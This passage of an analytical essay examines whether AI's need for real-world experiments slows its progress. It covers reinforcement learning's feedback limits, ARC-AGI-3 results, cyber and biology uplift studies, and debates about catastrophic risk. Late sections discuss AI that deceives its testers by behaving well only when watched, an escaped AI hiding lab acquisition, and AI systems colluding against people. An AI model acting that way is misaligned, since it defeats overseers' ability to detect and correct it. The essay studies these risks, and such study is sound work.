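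In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed considers a similar scheme, in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera and explains their work aloud. He agrees that it may happen but doubts that it would work quickly. He expects that the first months of recordings wouldn't be good enough and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. Delays like these could add several years.

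A bigger problem is that the sum counts only hours of work, while a learner also needs to know how the work turned out. Suppose each person works 160 hours a month and makes one attempt at a time.

| Time from action to result | Complete attempts recorded in four months |
|---|---|
| One hour | 640,000 |
| One week | about 17,000 |
| One month | 4,000 |
| Six months | 0 |

The recordings would contain plenty of results for bookkeeping or customer service, but none for a task that takes six months to show a result. Recording a million people instead of 1,000 wouldn't change that. The consequences of a surgeon's choice of artificial hip may take 15 years to appear.

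Old records can fill part of this gap, since hospitals and investment firms keep files that connect past decisions to later outcomes. People in jobs where results take years don't learn mainly from their own results either. An investor whose funds run for ten years may see only three or four of them finish in a career. An AI that had studied thousands of old funds might do better than any of these investors. But the files cover only decisions that people made. If the AI preferred a new strategy, it would have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether it worked.

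Rare events cause similar difficulties. If a worker meets a certain emergency once in 30 years, 333 years of recordings will contain about 11 examples. Cameras on every soldier in a country at peace would record no battles.

Proving that a system is good enough can also take a lot of data, however quickly the system learned. Someone dies on American roads for about every 80 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was lower. Less serious crashes are more common and so provide evidence sooner, but someone must then show that fewer of them means fewer deaths.

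Companies may also refuse to share their data, because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them enough to share it, or promise to use each company's data only in an AI for that company. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion, but that guess doesn't cover governments.

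### One bit per attempt

Companies increasingly train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, then receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. The feedback delay, the time between an action and finding out whether it worked, is therefore at least as long as the rest of the attempt. Ord examined the consequences in a 2025 analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

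Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. They receive the right answer immediately after each prediction, and each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and perhaps 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce from 10,000 to over a million tokens before it receives a pass or fail result. Ord estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

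If p is the chance of success, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

Like any yes-or-no test, this provides at most one bit on average. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a success provides 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures provides only about 0.015, so the average is 0.08. The table shows how long a learner would need to collect 100 bits by making one attempt after another.

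| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | If an attempt takes a minute | If an attempt takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.7 hours | 8 years |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.6 hours | 18 years |
| 1% | 0.08 | 21 hours | 103 years |

AI systems can shorten this time by working in parallel. A thousand copies that shared what they learned could make the 1,238 attempts in the bottom row in two months instead of 103 years. In a simulation, this would only require more computing. In the world, it would require over a thousand companies or hospital wards willing to take part in attempts that fail 99 times in 100. Each attempt would also still take a month, so the copies could learn from each other's results only once a month.

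Intermediate rewards would also help. A supervisor who scored a month-long project every day would provide feedback about 30 times as often, and Forethought thinks rewarding each step could bring a large, one-time increase in data. But the supervisor would have to know which early steps lead to success. A daily score is a surrogate endpoint, and it can mislead an AI just as irregular heartbeats misled doctors.

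The reward could also contain more information than whether the model passed or failed. Ord notes that a detailed numerical score could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. A reader's comment on Dwarkesh Patel's blog points out that DeepMind's AlphaGo received hundreds of bits from each game, because it learned to imitate the moves that its lengthy search had selected. That search relied on a perfect simulation of Go.

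More importantly, the limit of one bit comes from the training method, not the world. Someone whose restaurant fails after a month has also seen which dishes customers sent back and which evenings were empty. An AI that could learn from everything it observed during an attempt would get far more than one bit, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

A model that already knows a lot can improve from only a few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning sometimes improves language models greatly in as few as ten training steps, though each step may use many attempts. Its explanation is that these few bits are all about the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. But reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, because that takes far more information.

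Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning produces depth in a narrow task rather than breadth. For example, DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't have played noughts and crosses against a child. If he is right, an AI could become good at month-long tasks it can already almost do, but it might have to practise each kind separately, as Reed expects.

### Does forming new concepts require a body?

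Genewein and colleagues describe another way AI might depend on the physical world. They consider the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity if its training data were just as extensive but contained only science from before Newton, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation.

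To go beyond human concepts, an AI might therefore have to find new ones in raw measurements and test them against reality. Genewein and colleagues call this need for physical testing the "embodied bottleneck". If the bottleneck applied to AI research as a whole, intelligence could grow only as fast as experimental science advanced.

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. He argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because somebody who experiences the world has to connect symbols to physical things. His argument is disputed, and it grew out of a debate about consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces Lerchner's reasoning to earlier thinkers, including the philosopher John Searle, and uses it to argue that symbolic computation isn't enough for consciousness. Someone could agree with that and still believe that an unconscious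 machine can form new concepts. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the more moderate claim that having a body provides mental structures that training on language can't, and acknowledges that the stronger theory behind this claim has critics.

The example of science before Newton doesn't settle the matter either. People in 1600 had bodies and experiences but couldn't have worked out general relativity, because they lacked both the concepts and the evidence, such as precise measurements of Mercury's orbit. AlphaFold is some evidence against Lerchner, because it found patterns in measured protein structures that no biologist had written down. He could reply that these patterns aren't concepts, or that people had already decided what to measure and how to record it.

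An AI would have to test its ideas about the physical world even if Lerchner's premise is wrong, but waiting for experiments would then mainly slow fields like biology and the manufacture of better chips. If he is right, improvements in software would eventually depend on physical experiments too. Genewein and colleagues add that a large group of AI systems might far surpass people even if no single system could form a new concept.

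### How efficiently AI systems learn now

AI systems still need far more language than children do. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has heard between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the figure at 10 to 100 million by adolescence. Large language models learn from trillions of words. The comparison is rough, because children also see and touch things and get answers when they speak.

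The gap between models and children is clearer when models train on about as many words as a child hears. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested whether models know which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. Their scores levelled off at about 75 per cent, even after 100 million words, whereas children reach 90 per cent by age six.

Children also get better at learning as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can learn "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age to the power κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and a child 10 per cent older would have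 10 per cent higher odds. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3, which makes the older child's odds about three times as high.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found a κ of about 1, meaning the models didn't become more efficient as they learned. But the models were versions of the old GPT-2, so the result may not apply to the best current systems.

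A better training method might remove much of the difference. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies artificial data in which small patterns combine into larger ones over several levels. A model that predicts tokens needs exponentially more data as the number of levels grows. The paper proves that a model that predicts its own internal summaries of the data needs almost the same amount however many levels there are. Real language is messier than this artificial data, so the saving in data could be much smaller in practice.

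For Forethought's argument, the more relevant measure is how much experience a trained system needs to learn one more thing, so learning a first language isn't the best comparison. Transformer mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. But the teenager has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

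ARC-AGI-3 measures this with simple games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used about half as many. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

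Astra achieved this with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with that software and 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the standard software, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol's score on the public games also rose, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

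The human players were about 500 members of the public, not experts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard was the second-best player, but this made the scores depend too much on luck. Beating the median player is easier than beating the second-best. It is also unclear how much Astra had already practiced on similar games.

Even so, this is good evidence that a trained AI can learn an unfamiliar task from less experience than a person needs. It appeared four months after Reed's essay and supports Forethought's view of how many attempts an AI requires. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, business or war, because ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and goals, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can try again without waiting months for a result.

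## What slow learning changes about catastrophic risk

If an AI needs years of experiments to master the physical world, people may have years to notice that it is dangerous and stop it. This argument from slow learning to safety has three premises:

- An AI could cause a catastrophe only with new physical technology or near-perfect foresight.
- It could get either of these only by learning from the world, which is slow.
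- People would see it learning and would have time to respond.

A catastrophe here means something like a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The argument also covers people who use AI to do harm. It fails if any premise is false, and it assumes that people would use the time well.

### Capability and power

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people will have time to respond. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, so they would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than try to guarantee that very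 powerful systems behave well.

They expect AI to gain power slowly because organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work done in them. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of practice on real roads only as far as safety allowed.

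A slow rollout should also produce warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts a similar system with something important.

Their argument is about how people use AI, so it would still apply if AI research became enormously faster. It is fairly convincing for products that hospitals and companies choose to buy. But criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, and they can tolerate a tool that often fails. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Cotra wants to know when AI will first do great harm, which depends on the least cautious users. She objects that Narayanan is instead asking when it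 will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most cautious users, such as those in medicine and law.

To counter deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a large omission because controlling armed forces is one of the most direct kinds of power an AI could acquire.

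### Harm that needs nothing new

People already know how to do enormous damage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and coups have brought down more than 200 governments since 1950, mostly with ordinary weapons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how AI could make seizing power easier. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. If AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems would not need anyone else's cooperation. Replacing soldiers and officials would take better drones and software than armies have now, but not a scientific breakthrough, and governments might install the systems themselves.

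An AI that can keep correcting its course needs only short forecasts, so it wouldn't need near-perfect foresight to cause a catastrophe. It may not need a large advantage over people either, since a fraudster who wants to rob a bank only has to fool one employee. It would need a larger advantage to take on several governments at once.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much harm is possible without new knowledge. The malware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the malware used, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Narayanan and Kapoor count slow adoption as a protection against AI, but here it delayed the defence.

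The premise that catastrophe requires new technology is more plausible for the most extreme outcomes. To do without people altogether, an AI would need mines, power stations and chip factories that run without human workers, which nobody has. Until it had them, it would have a practical reason to keep people alive, but it could still do harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

### A century of progress in a decade

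MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, much as Amodei expects for biology. They calculate that total research effort, by people and AI together, would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, for a total of 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. Over ten years, that is about ten million-fold growth, roughly a thousand times what their estimate requires.

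This margin may not be enough, because multiplying by ten assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Under the earlier formula, if experimentation stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, a tenfold increase in research output requires about 4,000 times as much thinking. If the elasticity is 0.5, output can at most double, so a margin of a thousand or even a million would not be enough.

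MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI would design far better experiments and that people would move into laboratory work to run more of them. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That is true, but an average is a poor guide to danger, because five years of progress in one branch of biology could threaten everyone, while fifty years in pure mathematics might be harmless.

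Progress could also fall far short of their forecast and still be alarming. If technology advanced 2.5 times as fast as usual, instead of ten times, the world would get 25 years of progress in each decade. The 25 years after 1925 brought radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. Slow experiments are a good reason to reject forecasts of a transformation within days, but they would have to slow progress much further to make the coming decades safe.

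### Computer security and laboratory biology

Feedback is much faster in some of the fields that matter most for catastrophic risk than in others. In computer security, an AI that practises on a copy of a program can find out within seconds whether an attack has worked, so it can make as many attempts as its computing power allows.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in AI's cyber capability by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview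 and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours.

Six tasks are too few to show how quickly performance falls off as tasks get longer, and AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long most of the tasks in the set take. AISI also limited how much text the models could produce for each task, so its results understate their abilities. In separate tests on two simulated company networks, Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. But those networks were small and had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. AISI doesn't claim that the results would apply to defended systems, where a failed attempt may alert somebody.

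Defenders get fast feedback too. Narayanan thinks the balance between attack and defence matters more than attacking ability alone. He would like regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, similar to one that the American military research agency DARPA ended in 2016. If attackers improved relative to defenders as AI advanced, he would see that as a reason to consider slowing down. But such contests would leave out the weeks or months organisations take to install a fix.

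Biology gives slower feedback, and somebody has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that required skills similar to those needed to make a virus. Half could use the best language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant.

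With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

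The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they mostly lacked practical skill. Trained biologists already have that skill, so the trial shows little about how much AI would help them.

Novices seem to gain far more from AI when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices with AI also succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. The null result from Hong and colleagues may therefore depend on the tasks they chose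 or the models they used.

Narayanan is more worried about pandemics than about computer security, and he thinks the world is very badly prepared for them even without AI. Cotra asked him what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide school students through making a deadly virus. He said he would rather tighten controls on the materials needed than pause AI development, but he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if it would really keep this ability from attackers.

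### What laboratories, robots and helpers would change

An AI has no hands, but it could hire people or persuade them to help, and AI is already better than professionals at some kinds of persuasion. It could also use machines. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI wrote a procedure that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. A research project involves much more than one procedure, but this result shows that a lack of manual skill doesn't always have to stop a novice.

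MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human workers at first, who would run many more experiments in parallel, and to replace them with robots later. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, but expect it to improve rapidly. They think industrial output could double every few years, or even every few months, once robots can build factories and more robots.

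This would loosen some of the limits on learning much more than others:

| Limit | Effect of more laboratories, robots or helpers |
|---|---|
| Nobody to do manual work | Removes the limit |
| Too few experiments at once | Loosens it in proportion to the number of laboratories |
| Noisy measurements | Loosens it, with diminishing returns |
| Experiments that depend on earlier results | Loosens it somewhat, if the agent can run the likely next steps in advance |
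| Time for cells to grow or illnesses to develop | None |
| Growth of errors in a chaotic system | None on the rate, but the agent may be able to correct the errors as they appear |

The remaining limits would seriously delay an agent that had to develop a new biological technology. They would also delay the people defending against it, as trials delayed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. In an epidemic, the defenders are often the ones who have to wait for new biological knowledge.

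Acquiring laboratories also makes an agent easier to notice, because it has to pay for equipment, deal with suppliers and employ people who might talk. An AI that had escaped its owner's control would find this hard to hide. But a company or government that trusted an AI would give it laboratories openly, and nobody would treat this as a warning sign.

### Whether people would notice in time

Suppose a dangerous project takes T months, people notice it after D months, and they then need R months to respond. They can stop it only if

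D + R < T

If the project takes 60 months, and people notice it after 20 and need 24 more to respond, they have 16 months to spare. If AI makes the project three times faster, it takes 20 months. That is not sudden, but people would be too late even if they noticed the project on the first day. Slow learning therefore protects people only if they can respond faster than the AI can learn.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that responses would keep up, because human thinking and institutional schedules are hard to speed up. They imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster, so that its 13 days would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but governments would still have to trust them and agree with one another.

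Slow work in the physical world can also stay hidden. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not grasp its scale until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

An AI that deceives people would be even harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have already shown deceptive behaviour, but consider this an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. A long period of testing is valuable if those methods work, but if they don't, a system that behaves well whenever people are watching will pass every test, and people will have more reason to trust it as the years pass.

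Cotra worries mainly that AI companies will use their systems mostly for AI research, so the outside world will see few effects until late. She suggests that an AI that had practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to learn a job like law. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because much of the learning has to happen in real use. He expects progress to be gradual, partly by default and partly because people can choose to make it so. He would let weaker models spread so that defences can develop alongside them. Cotra replies that this relies on some AI systems to keep others in check, and that the systems might cooperate against people instead.

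Narayanan told Cotra it would count against his view if skills learned in games transferred well to open-ended tasks, or if a general-purpose assistant could soon handle email and book flights reliably without special preparation. He said he would also change his views substantially if AI companies' internal records showed them giving AI authority over broad areas of work, including control of large sums of money.

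Since that conversation in April 2025, new evidence has favoured Cotra's view, but none of these tests has been fully met. Astra learned efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, but only in games. AI now leads a share of Anthropic's research, which is closer to what Narayanan described, but this covers only research and people still supervise it. Cotra and Narayanan both want AI companies to disclose more about how they use their own systems. That would help outsiders notice a dangerous change sooner, but they would still need time to agree on a response.
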